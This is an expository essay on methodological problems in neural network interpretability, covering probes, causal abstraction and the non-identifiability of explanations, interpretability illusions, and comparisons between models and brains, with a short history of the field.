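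If the model uses the structure that the probe detects, "opens" should become more probable, and an edit toward the right noun should correct some of the model's errors. This could happen in every model even if probe accuracy did not predict BLiMP scores across models. If the edit has no more effect than a random one, a second test is necessary. "The keys near the cabinet" and "Near the keys the cabinet" have the same nouns in the same order but different subjects. If swapping the whole activation between them at that layer changes the verb, the model has information about the subject that the probe did not detect. If the swap has no effect either, that activation probably plays no part in the choice of verb.

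Tucker and colleagues' edits were a version of the first test, but Agarwal and colleagues report that the effects were not robust across models or probes. Repeating the edits on all 32 models would show whether the models that respond to them are also the ones that get agreement right.

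## Can an intervention single out one explanation?

Researchers turned to interventions because a probe can detect information that a network never uses. A researcher might swap part of the activation at "cabinet" between "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" and find that the verb changes just as the proposed algorithm predicts. But another algorithm, or another part of the network, might have passed the same test.

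In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if only one value fits the data and the stated assumptions. If every measurement depends only on the sum of two numbers, for example, no amount of data will reveal the numbers themselves. Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, where an explanation is identifiable if it alone meets the criteria researchers have set. They count two explanations as rivals only if both address the same behavior with the same kind of simplification but differ on the algorithm or its location in the network.

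Two invented algorithms for subject-verb agreement show how rival explanations can arise. One stores the subject's number and uses it to choose the verb. The other stores the last noun's number and whether the subject matches it, and uses both to choose the verb. In "The keys to the cabinet", the last noun is singular and the subject does not match it, so the second algorithm chooses a plural verb. Both algorithms always choose the right verb, so no minimal pair can distinguish them.

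An interchange intervention seems able to single out one explanation. In one example, the base is "The keys to the cabinet" and the source is "The keys to the cabinets". Both subjects are plural, so copying the subject's number from the source to the base changes nothing, and the subject algorithm predicts "open". Copying the record of whether the nouns match changes that record to "match". The last noun in the base is still singular, so the matching algorithm predicts "opens".

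Suppose the network's activation is (s, l), where s is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, l does the same for the last noun, and later layers choose the verb from s alone. Swapping s gives exactly the results the subject algorithm predicts. A researcher could instead recode the activation as (s × l, l), whose first number is 1 when the nouns match. The base becomes (−1, −1) and the source (1, 1). Copying the first number from source to base gives (1, −1), which decodes to s = −1 and l = −1, so the network writes "opens", as the matching algorithm predicts. This holds for every base and source, so both algorithms reach an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 1 on the same activation. The rotations in distributed alignment search (DAS) cannot do this recoding because they cannot multiply two coordinates. Which algorithms pass the test therefore depends on which alignment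 maps are allowed.

### A map for every algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map has no limits except that it must be reversible and treat each layer separately. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
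- Different inputs never produce identical activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is deep and wide enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second, if we ignore numerical rounding, and argue that language models usually come close enough to the third.

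In the proof, the inputs are countable, so the network can reach only countably many activations at each layer. Since there are uncountably many real numbers, the map can replace each reachable activation with a vector in which each coordinate alone identifies that activation. One coordinate is then enough to work out the whole input and the value of any variable in any algorithm, so a coordinate labelled "subject's number" contains the subject's number along with the value of every other variable.

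An intervention then mixes coordinates from different inputs, which creates vectors that no ordinary sentence produces, and the map has to turn each of these back into an activation. The algorithm determines which verb should follow, and infinitely many activations make the network output that verb, so the map assigns an unused one to each mixture. The network outputs the predicted verb because the map is, in effect, an infinite lookup table of the algorithm's answers.

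Nobody could write down such a table, and Sutter and colleagues compare it to an extreme form of overfitting. The result matters because the definition of causal abstraction does not exclude the table. Without some limit on the map, every algorithm that solves the task can reach perfect IIA, so a perfect score is not evidence for one over another.

### Alignment with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues tested whether powerful maps cause trouble in practice by comparing three kinds. One leaves the neurons as they are, one is a rotation, as in DAS, and one is a nonlinear map made from a reversible neural network, which they could make more powerful by adding layers.

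They began with small networks that compare two pairs of objects, a task Geiger and colleagues had used to test DAS. With a rotation, the IIA fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study. With the nonlinear map, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so researchers could no longer use a drop in IIA to find where the network stopped storing the two comparisons separately. The nonlinear map also reached an IIA above 80% in networks with random weights, where guessing gives about 50%.

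The algorithm that stores the first object stayed near 50% accuracy with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. The nonlinear map did not exceed 55% even on its 1,280,000 training examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained it on only 1,000 examples, it fitted more than 99% of them. They concluded that the map probably lacked the capacity to represent the complicated function in the proof.

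The next experiments tested Pythia language models of four sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters, on the indirect object task, in which the model must name the person who receives something. The algorithm stores whether the person giving the object is the first or the second of the two people introduced, and outputs the other name. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet with a nonlinear map the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% in randomly initialized models of all four sizes. The theorem does not cover this result, since a random model does not solve the task. The map must have supplied much of the computation.

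As training progressed, simpler maps became sufficient. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task at around step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers scored nearly perfectly at every stage, including before training, as did one with four layers, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. Rotations improved roughly as the model's accuracy did and came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model. The simplest map that works is therefore more informative than the best score any map can reach.

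### From powerful probes to powerful maps

This problem had already come up in work on probes. Hewitt and Liang showed with control tasks that a large probe can memorize labels, and Pimentel, a co-author of the alignment-map proof, had argued in 2020 that activations contain as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. That argument and the alignment-map proof both assume that different inputs give different activations, and both show that a powerful enough probe or alignment map will succeed whatever the network has learned.

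A probe only reads a network's activations, so a powerful one can make information look easier to use than it is. An alignment map also changes the activations, so a powerful map can itself perform steps that the network appears to carry out. Researchers therefore still need to limit the tool's power when they test whether a network uses information, not just whether the information is present.

The remedies for probing also apply to causal methods. Sutter and colleagues mention control tasks, which Arora and colleagues applied to causal methods in 2024, and measures that weigh accuracy against complexity. None of these settled how simple a probe should be. The dilemma in the title of Sutter and colleagues' paper is that a researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly, while one who allows nonlinear maps has no principled limit on how complex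 the maps can be. They find it suggestive that the accuracy of rotations closely matches the model's, but admit that they cannot formally justify preferring rotations for that reason. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

How much a restriction to linear maps would miss depends on how often networks store variables nonlinearly. Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 that small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence stored each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues cite the circular representation of weekdays as nonlinear, but Geiger and colleagues classify it as a linear feature with several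 dimensions, and a rotation can isolate the plane that contains the circle. Linear maps are a reasonable starting point for language models, though this is based on the models examined so far and could change.

### Generalization as a limit on maps

Geiger and colleagues accept the proof and compare it to the triviality arguments of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that under loose definitions of "running a program", almost any physical system runs almost any program. They still define a network as implementing an algorithm whenever some map connects the two, because such a map would in principle allow perfect control of the network. But they argue that some true claims of this kind explain nothing.

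Geiger and colleagues think an explanation should help predict what a system will do in cases not yet observed. Suppose a child can say whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces. If the child is comparing the two relations, the skill should extend to arrows that point up or down. An explanation of a network should likewise extend to new inputs, and perhaps to behavior after further training. Geiger and colleagues expect this only if the map relies on representations "native to how the system works". They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict how models would handle changed versions of a task, such as prices in another currency.

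The experiments on names are the best support for this reply. In the main test of the indirect object task, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely different names, none of their maps could align the random model with the algorithm. In the trained model, the nonlinear map still worked perfectly and the rotation fairly well.

However, the reply does not refute the proof, because the map in the proof is correct for every possible input and would pass any test of generalization. Researchers are protected because nobody could learn that map from a limited sample. Geiger and colleagues point out that such maps were hard to learn in Sutter and colleagues' experiments, but this was mainly true for the algorithm that stores the first object. For the other algorithms, powerful maps could be learned and worked on new examples of the same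 kind, even in random networks.

Generalization is therefore a useful test only when the new inputs differ in ways that matter, and the researcher has to decide which differences those are. For agreement, a map learned from sentences about keys and cabinets should also work for nouns and constructions it was not trained on. More than one explanation may still pass this test. In the invented example, recoding the activation as (s × l, l) works for every pair of nouns, so the matching algorithm would generalize as well as the subject algorithm. Only a preference for simpler maps, or for the variable that later layers read directly, rules out the matching algorithm.

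### Rival circuits in small networks

Rival explanations can also arise without a powerful map. Méloux and colleagues trained networks so small that they could check nearly every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". There are 56 equivalent formulas up to three operations deep.

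Méloux and colleagues first followed the approach of circuit researchers, removing parts of the network and keeping every subnetwork that still computed XOR perfectly. This left 85 circuits. For each one, they looked for logic gates that matched the values of the neurons, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They then followed the approach of causal abstraction researchers, starting from two algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched their variables. They found 159 mappings with an IIA of 1, including at least one for each algorithm. These mappings sorted the activations of particular neurons into true and false, so the lookup table in Sutter and colleagues' proof does not explain why so many mappings fit.

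As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of competing explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer competing explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates. Choosing the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out one explanation either.

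Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two rival explanations, so some of the thousands they found describe the same steps. To test a circuit, they check only whether it computes the right answers on its own, which is weaker than the completeness test that Wang and colleagues applied to GPT-2 small. But the 159 mappings with a perfect IIA passed the standard causal test, and they differed in algorithm as well as location.

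It is less clear what happens in large networks. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. A full circuit would need a valid first half, but the first half was too large to search. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in language models should explain why. They also consider whether the problem matters. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but give identical predictions. A researcher who wants only to predict or control a network could likewise accept several explanations, but one who claims to have found the network's algorithm could not.

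### The subspace illusion

A swap can also succeed by a route the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this an interpretability illusion in 2023. It affects interventions on a subspace, the part of an activation that lies along chosen directions, as in DAS.

Suppose an activation at "cabinet" consists of two values, p and q. The value of p is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but no later layer reads it. Later layers read q, but it is 0 in every ordinary sentence. The network gets the subject's grammatical number by another route, and in a plural sentence the lead of "open" over "opens" is 1 + 3q. The base "The keys to the cabinet" has the activation (1, 0), and the source "The key to the cabinet" has (−1, 0).

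Swapping p has no effect because nothing uses it, and swapping q has no effect because it is 0 in both sentences. If the researcher instead swaps the sum p + q and leaves the difference p − q at 1, the sum changes from 1 to −1 and the new activation is (0, −1). The lead of "open" becomes 1 − 3 = −2, and the network outputs "opens". The diagonal direction appears to hold the subject's number, although the swap worked by giving q a value that it never has in ordinary text. DAS is vulnerable to this because it searches for any direction whose swaps produce the predicted outputs.

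Wu, Geiger and other developers of DAS replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, the developers argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something is an illusion depends on the definition of causality. Méloux and colleagues report that the developers also defended their explanations as useful for prediction and manipulation. The two sides overlapped, since Geiger is also an author of the published version of the criticism.

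The reply is fair about control, since the diagonal direction in the example does control the verb. But it does not support the claim that the network normally carries the subject's number along that direction. To test that claim, a researcher can swap the direction's components separately and check whether the altered activations resemble any that ordinary sentences produce.

### Random networks and known answers

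One easy safeguard is the random-network check already described for probes. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied it to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a classifier, and found that the maps could look plausible even after they had randomized the classifier's weights. In 2025, Heap and colleagues applied it to sparse autoencoders and found readable features in random transformers, so such features are weak evidence about what training has produced.

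Because random weights preserve differences between words, such features may only reflect the input. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends randomizing a single block of layers, rotating a layer's activations at random, or using a partly trained copy of the network as baselines. Each comparison tests a different possible source of a result. In the paper, correlations between a random BERT's activations and the sentiment of 300 film reviews disappear after a standard correction for running many tests. Such corrections will not remove some other results, which are well above chance but no better than those from a random network.

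The paper also distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit. An explanation is underspecified when the evidence is too limited to choose between candidates. If the subject is the first noun in every training sentence, a probe cannot show whether the activations encode being the subject or being the first noun. The remedy is to restrict which explanations researchers accept, for instance by limiting the size of the probe. A behavior is overdetermined when several mechanisms in the network are each enough to produce it, as when two groups of attention heads both carry the information that the subject is plural to the verb. In that case, the remedy is to test the network further, usually with more targeted interventions.

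*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* associates underspecification mainly with probes and other predictive methods, and overdetermination mainly with causal ones. The alignment-map proof is an exception, because it concerns a causal method but the problem it identifies calls for the remedy for underspecification. The problem comes from accepting too many maps, and more swaps would not help because the lookup table already gives the right answer for every swap.

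Running a method on a random network tests whether it finds a mechanism where training has put none. The opposite check requires a system whose mechanism is known in advance, such as a small circuit that Geiger and colleagues describe. Like the rival algorithm for the task with two pairs of objects, the circuit records whether the left pair matches but never uses the record.

Swapping the record alone never changes the circuit's answer, so with balanced inputs an algorithm that relies on the record has an IIA of only 50%. But Geiger and colleagues also give a map that recodes the circuit's answer as whether it agrees with the record, counting "match" and "yes" as agreement. Suppose the left pair matches and the right pair does not, so the record is "match", the answer is "no" and the two disagree. Copying "different" from a source input into the record while keeping the disagreement changes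 the answer to "yes", which is what the algorithm predicts when both pairs differ. The answer matches the algorithm's prediction in every case, so the IIA is 100%, even though the circuit's designers know that the circuit does not follow the algorithm step by step.

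## Does predicting a system explain it?

Geiger and colleagues could tell that a perfect score was misleading because they had designed the circuit. Neuroscientists have no such design to check against, so they often judge a theory by how well it predicts new recordings. Suppose a theory predicts a reader's brain activity at "open" in "The keys to the cabinet open the door" using only the fact that it is the sixth word. The prediction could be very accurate, but the theory would not explain how the reader understands the sentence.

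Cao and Yamins would reply that success at a hard enough prediction is evidence of a shared mechanism. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) describe a related reason for optimism, that deep networks learn their computations from experience instead of receiving them from a researcher. Others accept only causal accounts as explanations. According to The Transmitter's essay, neuroscience and machine learning are exchanging approaches. Neuroscientists now rank models by predictive accuracy and train "foundation models" on large collections of recordings, while machine learning researchers look for causal circuits.

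### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscientists' methods on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 used in the Apple I computer. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviors and the transistors as its neurons.

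Jonas and Kording first lesioned a simulated microprocessor, forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Lesions to 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. Lesions to the rest stopped none. Each transistor belongs to a simple component, such as a circuit that adds binary digits, and a game fails if it needs that component before the first frame. Calling some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors" would therefore misdescribe what they do.

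To plot tuning curves for a microprocessor running video games, Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and compared its spike rate with the brightness of the pixel the chip had just drawn. A few transistors responded strongly to particular brightness levels. None of the five they present has a direct role in setting brightness, and the correlation probably arose from differences between stages of the game. An encoding model based on brightness could therefore predict these transistors' spike rates and still be wrong about what the transistors do.

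They then used dimensionality reduction to summarize the activity of all the transistors as six patterns over time. One pattern followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. When brain activity follows a variable in this way, neuroscientists often take it as a sign that the variable matters to the brain. Both of the chip's signals are real, but finding them reveals little about how the chip processes information.

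One method infers that one region influences another if the first region's past activity improves predictions of the second's. It found some real connections in the chip, but it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, on the other registers while the chip ran the game Pitfall. Even the chip's full wiring diagram was not enough to explain its behavior. *Multilevel Interpretability* makes the same point about the worm *C. elegans*, whose behavior biologists could not explain from a complete map of its neurons and their connections.

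Jonas and Kording judged that their results did not amount to understanding the chip because they knew what a good explanation of it includes. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out with its registers and arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, the adders of logic gates, and the gates of transistors. Jonas and Kording's methods found structure in the data but did not recover this hierarchy.

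Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brain cells are noisier and have far more inputs than transistors, and that evolution works differently from a team of engineers. But they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains than on the processor, which has one type of transistor, no randomness, and parts that a researcher can alter at will.

The chip may also be a poor stand-in for a trained network. It is a general-purpose machine, and the difference between Donkey Kong and Space Invaders lies mainly in the program it runs, so we shouldn't expect a transistor to specialize in one game. A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, and its parts can specialize. For example, removing unit 776 from Lakretz and colleagues' network harmed subject-verb agreement mainly when the subject was plural. They found this with sentences built to isolate one ability, whereas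 Jonas and Kording ran only the start of whole games. Jonas and Kording expected lesions to reveal more if researchers could control exactly which code the chip ran. Their study is strong evidence against reading a part's function directly from a lesion or a tuning curve, but weaker evidence against using either one in well-controlled experiments.

### What language models predict in the brain

Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best transformers predicted nearly all the explainable variance in some brain recordings. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues examined the same three datasets to find out which properties of the text produced this match between models and brain activity. They concentrated on GPT-2 XL, the model with the highest score, and on brain scans of people reading short passages in two experiments,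 one with nine participants and one with six.

The first problem was how earlier researchers had divided the data into fitting and test sets. Scans taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading. If researchers assign sentences at random, most test sentences have neighbors from the same passage in the fitting set. Feghhi and colleagues built a model that used only which passage each scan came from and when in the passage it was taken, with no information about the language. With random assignment, this model predicted the scans better than GPT-2 XL did. When they kept whole passages together, the ranking of GPT-2 XL's layers by how well they predicted the scans nearly reversed.

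They kept passages together from then on, and asked how much of GPT-2 XL's success simpler features could account for:

share = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_model

R² is the fraction of variance that a set of features explains in new recordings. Suppose GPT-2 XL alone explains 0.040, the simple features 0.030, and both together 0.036. GPT-2 XL then adds only 0.006 to the simple features, so they account for the other 0.034 of its R², or 85%. The table gives the actual shares as Feghhi and colleagues added more complex features.

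| Features | First experiment (%) | Second experiment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39.1 | 60.7 |
| + word vectors that ignore context | 81.2 | 90.1 |
| + the sense of each word in context | 86.2 | 92.5 |
| + sentence structure | 89.9 | 97.8 |

Most of the match therefore requires no information about how words combine. A model could do well on the example sentence by encoding its length and words, without encoding that "keys" is the subject. Sentence length and position also accounted for at least 98% of the success of an untrained GPT-2 XL. Others had taken that success as a sign that the transformer design itself resembles the brain. In the second dataset, recorded with electrodes, a word's position in the sentence accounted for 82% of the trained model's success. In the third, GPT-2 XL predicted no better than chance.

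Defenders of brain scores can point out that Feghhi and colleagues concede they analyzed no dataset with a large amount of recording per person, where complex features might add much more. Simple features can also be interesting, since the signal that tracks word position probably reflects the reader building up the meaning of the sentence. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) also finds the match between models and brains in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. However, neither the surprisal of the words nor how compactly each layer encoded them reproduced the pattern of which layers predicted brain activity best. This counts against the idea that models match the brain because both predict the next word.

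Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set a stricter standard. A model had to beat controls such as random features and its own features shifted in time, reproduce the pattern of matches between brains, and pass two further tests. None of the 146 final assessments met the standard, although 35 of 414 initial comparisons had a positive raw score. An artificial signal passed every test, so the standard could be met. But in one of the three main datasets, recordings from other people also failed the test of matching patterns, so a language model's failure on that test in that dataset is weak evidence that it differs from a brain.

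### Similarity that comes from the stimuli

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids fitting weights, but its scores can also mislead. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) constructed two systems that follow different rules. The similarity of two objects depends on the straight-line distance between their features in one system, and on the angle between those features, measured from the origin, in the other.

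Representational similarity analysis (RSA) can give a high score to two systems that represent stimuli differently. Suppose one system separates stimuli by the distance between them and the other by their direction from the origin. If birds lie near (4, 1) and bicycles near (1, 4), the groups are far apart and in different directions, so both systems separate them and the RSA score is high. Dogs near (1, 1) and airplanes near (4, 4) are just as far apart but lie in the same direction, so only the first system separates them and the score falls. Dujmović and colleagues call the high score between unlike systems a mimic effect, and the score's dependence on the choice of stimuli a modulation effect. They report both in comparisons that use recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and humans.

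The same could happen with agreement. Suppose a brain area represents whether the subject is plural, and a network layer represents only the number of letters in the second word. The area and the layer would arrange phrases that begin "The key" and "The keys" identically. Adding "The mouse" and "The mice", where the plural is shorter, would reveal the difference.

Similarity among the inputs can also inflate similarity scores between networks, even networks with random weights. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) corrects centered kernel alignment for this. After the correction, two image networks with random weights scored 0.43, compared with 0.72 for a trained network and a further-trained version of it.

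*Statistical inference on representational geometries* argues for RSA because a suitably processed table of distances captures all the information any linear readout could extract, and researchers can compare it across animals and models. Its preprint adds statistical methods, tested in simulations, for judging whether a result would hold for other people and stimuli. These methods make scores more reliable, but if plurals are longer than singulars throughout the set of possible stimuli, the misleading match will recur with every new sample.

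Critics therefore want researchers to choose stimuli that distinguish between rival explanations. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2024) call for representational similarity analysis (RSA) studies that manipulate images for theoretical reasons. The abstract contrasts vision networks' high RSA scores with the networks' failure to account for most psychology experiments on vision. Bowers and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers should vary one feature of a stimulus at a time and compare a network's behavior with people's.

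Such tests have had mixed results. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* reports that networks and people responded the same way to changes in stimulus energy, but notes that the stimulus itself, rather than a shared mechanism, may explain the match. In *Distinguishing mirror from glass*, which used images chosen to be diagnostic of human vision, even a network optimized to resemble people matched the average human response less closely than individual people did. Defenders can fairly ask which failures matter. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, argue that researchers often don't know which human functions a network should reproduce, and so cannot say what would falsify it as a model.

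### Important features with little variance

Encoding models and RSA tend to treat a signal as important in proportion to how much of the variation in activity it accounts for. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, challenge that assumption with experiments from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They trained a small network to answer two yes-or-no questions about each input, an easy one whose answer was a linear function of the input and a hard one whose answer was a highly nonlinear function. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, but in its last hidden layer the answer to the easy question explained over 50% of the variance and the answer to the hard one only about 5%.

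This made the results of representational similarity analysis (RSA) misleading. Networks trained on both questions looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard question did not look particularly similar to each other. One reason is that networks learn simple features first and then represent them more strongly. Training on the hard question first narrowed this gap. Another reason is that networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which produce different patterns of activity.

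Suppose a network's activation at "cabinet" is (3l, s), where l is 1 if the last noun is plural and −1 if it is singular, and s is defined the same way for the subject. If each noun is plural half the time, independently of the other, the last noun explains 90% of the activation's variance, but the network's choice of verb could still depend entirely on s.

If two brains compute the same feature in incompatible ways, neither brain's activity can predict that part of the other's, and a noise ceiling set by comparing them treats it as noise. A model could then reach the ceiling without computing the feature. This is a problem for the way neuroscientists set noise ceilings, and for Cao and Yamins's comparison of a network with a second monkey.

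Lampinen and colleagues do not conclude that studying activations is useless. In their experiments, the easy features affected behavior, and the networks that looked alike shared some computations. The frequent similarity between networks and brains might come from easy features that any system learns, or from real limits on which solutions are efficient. The second possibility is close to Cao and Yamins's view. Lampinen and colleagues have not shown that brains have the same biases as their networks.

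### Predictions that survive intervention

On one view, which The Transmitter's essay illustrates with L-DOPA, a causal account is an invariant prediction, meaning one that still holds after an intervention. Suppose two numbers in an activation, a and b, are both 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and later layers compute the lead of "open" over "opens" as 2a. On ordinary sentences, the formulas 2a, 2b and a + b all predict the lead perfectly. If a researcher sets b to −1 in a plural sentence, the formulas predict 2, −2 and 0. The lead is still 2, so only 2a still predicts it correctly.

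*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* generalizes the idea by requiring an explanation to answer a chosen set of questions about the network. 2b answers questions about ordinary sentences as well as 2a does, but it fails on questions about interventions on b. Much of the dispute is therefore about which questions an explanation has to answer, and the paper recommends that researchers state which ones they have chosen.

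According to The Transmitter's essay, invariant prediction may be necessary for a causal account but is not enough. The formula 2a does not show how the network computed a from "keys", or which components turn it into a verb. Finding those components again raises the problems of intractable circuit searches and misleading interventions. The essay adds that a simplified description can fit a network's behavior on familiar data but fail on new kinds of input.

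Lampinen and colleagues add that researchers usually find targets for intervention with the same analyses that favor strong features. Researchers may then confirm that the easy feature matters without testing the hard one. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other causes, making one mechanism among several look like the only one. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behavior as completely as possible, because behavior that the known features don't control is a sign that a feature is missing.

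Prediction can help researchers find an explanation even if they require it to be causal. Glaser, Benjamin, Kording and colleagues list benchmarking simple models of the brain as one use of machine learning in neuroscience. If a theory of a cell explains 20% of the variance in its responses and a flexible network explains 60%, the theory has left something out, even if nobody understands the network.

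## How the standards shaped research questions and disputes between labs

Researchers who accept different kinds of evidence tend to choose different questions, models and test sentences. A group that trusts probes needs annotated text, so it often studies properties that annotators have already marked, such as parts of speech. A group that trusts interventions needs pairs of inputs that should lead to different outputs, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The table shows what each standard leads researchers to ask about subject-verb agreement.

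| Standard | Typical question | Typical models and data | Accepted evidence | Usual criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability | At which layer can a probe tell that "keys" is the subject? | BERT, annotated newspaper text | Probe accuracy above a control | The model may not use the information |
| Behavior | Does the model prefer "open" to "opens"? | Many models, minimal pairs | Right choices where shortcuts fail | Different procedures give the same answers |
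| Causal abstraction | Does the model store the subject's number and use it to choose the verb? | Small networks, Pythia, paired prompts | High interchange intervention accuracy | Rival algorithms may also pass |
| Localization | Which heads carry the plural to the verb? | GPT-2 small, template prompts | A circuit that reproduces the behavior | The score depends on the ablation |
| Prediction | How well does the subject's number predict activity at "open"? | Vision and language models, brain recordings | Accurate predictions for new stimuli | A confounded feature may predict as well |
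| Usefulness | Does knowing the mechanism help fix errors? | Recent chat models, safety tasks | Better results than simpler methods | Success may not carry over |

The review by Graichen and colleagues is the best evidence for this pattern in research on grammar. It covers 337 articles, chosen from 636 candidates, that report 3,074 results. BERT alone accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%.

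In the review, probing dominates work on parts of speech and parse trees, while behavioral tests dominate work on negation and pronoun reference. Graichen and colleagues point out that tagging parts of speech is easy to set up as a classification problem. Psycholinguists had already written controlled sentences that others could adapt for behavioral tests. Comparing how well models handle parts of speech and negation therefore partly means comparing two methods.

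Researchers with different standards also tend to study different models. Probing studies mostly use bidirectional models such as BERT, while circuit researchers prefer models that read only from left to right, such as GPT-2. Of the articles, 59% test only bidirectional models, 28% only left-to-right ones, and 13% both. A probing result and a circuit result about grammatical agreement therefore often concern different kinds of network, in which case neither can refute the other.

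Graichen and colleagues classify 140 articles, or 42%, as mechanistic, but only 19% use interventions, so many researchers must have looked inside a network without changing anything. The review leaves out blog posts, where many circuit researchers published their early work, so it probably underestimates how common interventions were.

### The fall in probing studies

In their review, Graichen and colleagues found that the number of probing studies of bidirectional models fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. They suggest that researchers had become more aware of the method's limitations, and single out an influential critique by Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel. Belinkov was an early user of probes and had co-authored Adi and colleagues' study of sentence vectors. His article, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), gathered objections that researchers had raised separately, including the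 lack of proper baselines and the gap between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. Its subtitle, "Promises, Shortcomings, and Advances", suggests that he did not want researchers to abandon probes.

The dates fit this explanation only loosely. The article came out as a preprint in February 2021 and in a journal in 2022, so researchers could read it well before the year in which the review counts 27 studies. A delayed effect is possible, since research takes time to publish. But Hewitt and Liang published their control tasks in 2019, and other critiques followed, including *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022). If criticism caused the fall, it was probably the combined effect of several critiques.

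There are other explanations for the drop in the probing figures. The figures cover only bidirectional models, and researchers were moving to left-to-right models at the time. Graichen and colleagues also count a study as mechanistic if it combines probes with other ways of examining a network's internals, so a researcher who took Belinkov's advice and added an intervention to a probing experiment would disappear from the probing figures while still using probes. A general decline in research on syntax explains less, because although Graichen and colleagues report that this research peaked in 2022, they list more than 50 articles for each of the two years.

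Graichen and colleagues say only that the critique "possibly" explains the decline. Their database is public, so someone could check whether the number of behavioral studies of bidirectional models fell as sharply. If it did, the change of models would be the better explanation.

Outside research on syntax, probes are popular again. In an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called himself "a big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. Belinkov's main objection matters less when a probe is used for detection. Someone who uses a probe to detect harmful requests needs it to be accurate on new requests, but doesn't have to claim that the model uses the same information.

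### Two communities

Linguists and NLP researchers had built their own institutions by the time many of today's interpretability researchers arrived. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of them struggled to find an audience until they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. It immediately became one of the most popular workshops at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In 2020 the ACL's main conference added a track for interpretability and analysis.

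The term "mechanistic interpretability" came from research on images. Chris Olah coined it and first used it publicly in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that he and other OpenAI researchers began in March 2020. At the time, interpretability in computer vision mostly meant saliency maps. Olah wanted to distinguish his study of neurons and weights from these maps, which many of his colleagues distrusted.

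Circuits were a new approach in computer vision. But when Olah and others moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field where researchers had already examined individual neurons, interpreted attention heads and disabled parts of networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe therefore see the newcomers' goals and methods as continuing existing work on language.

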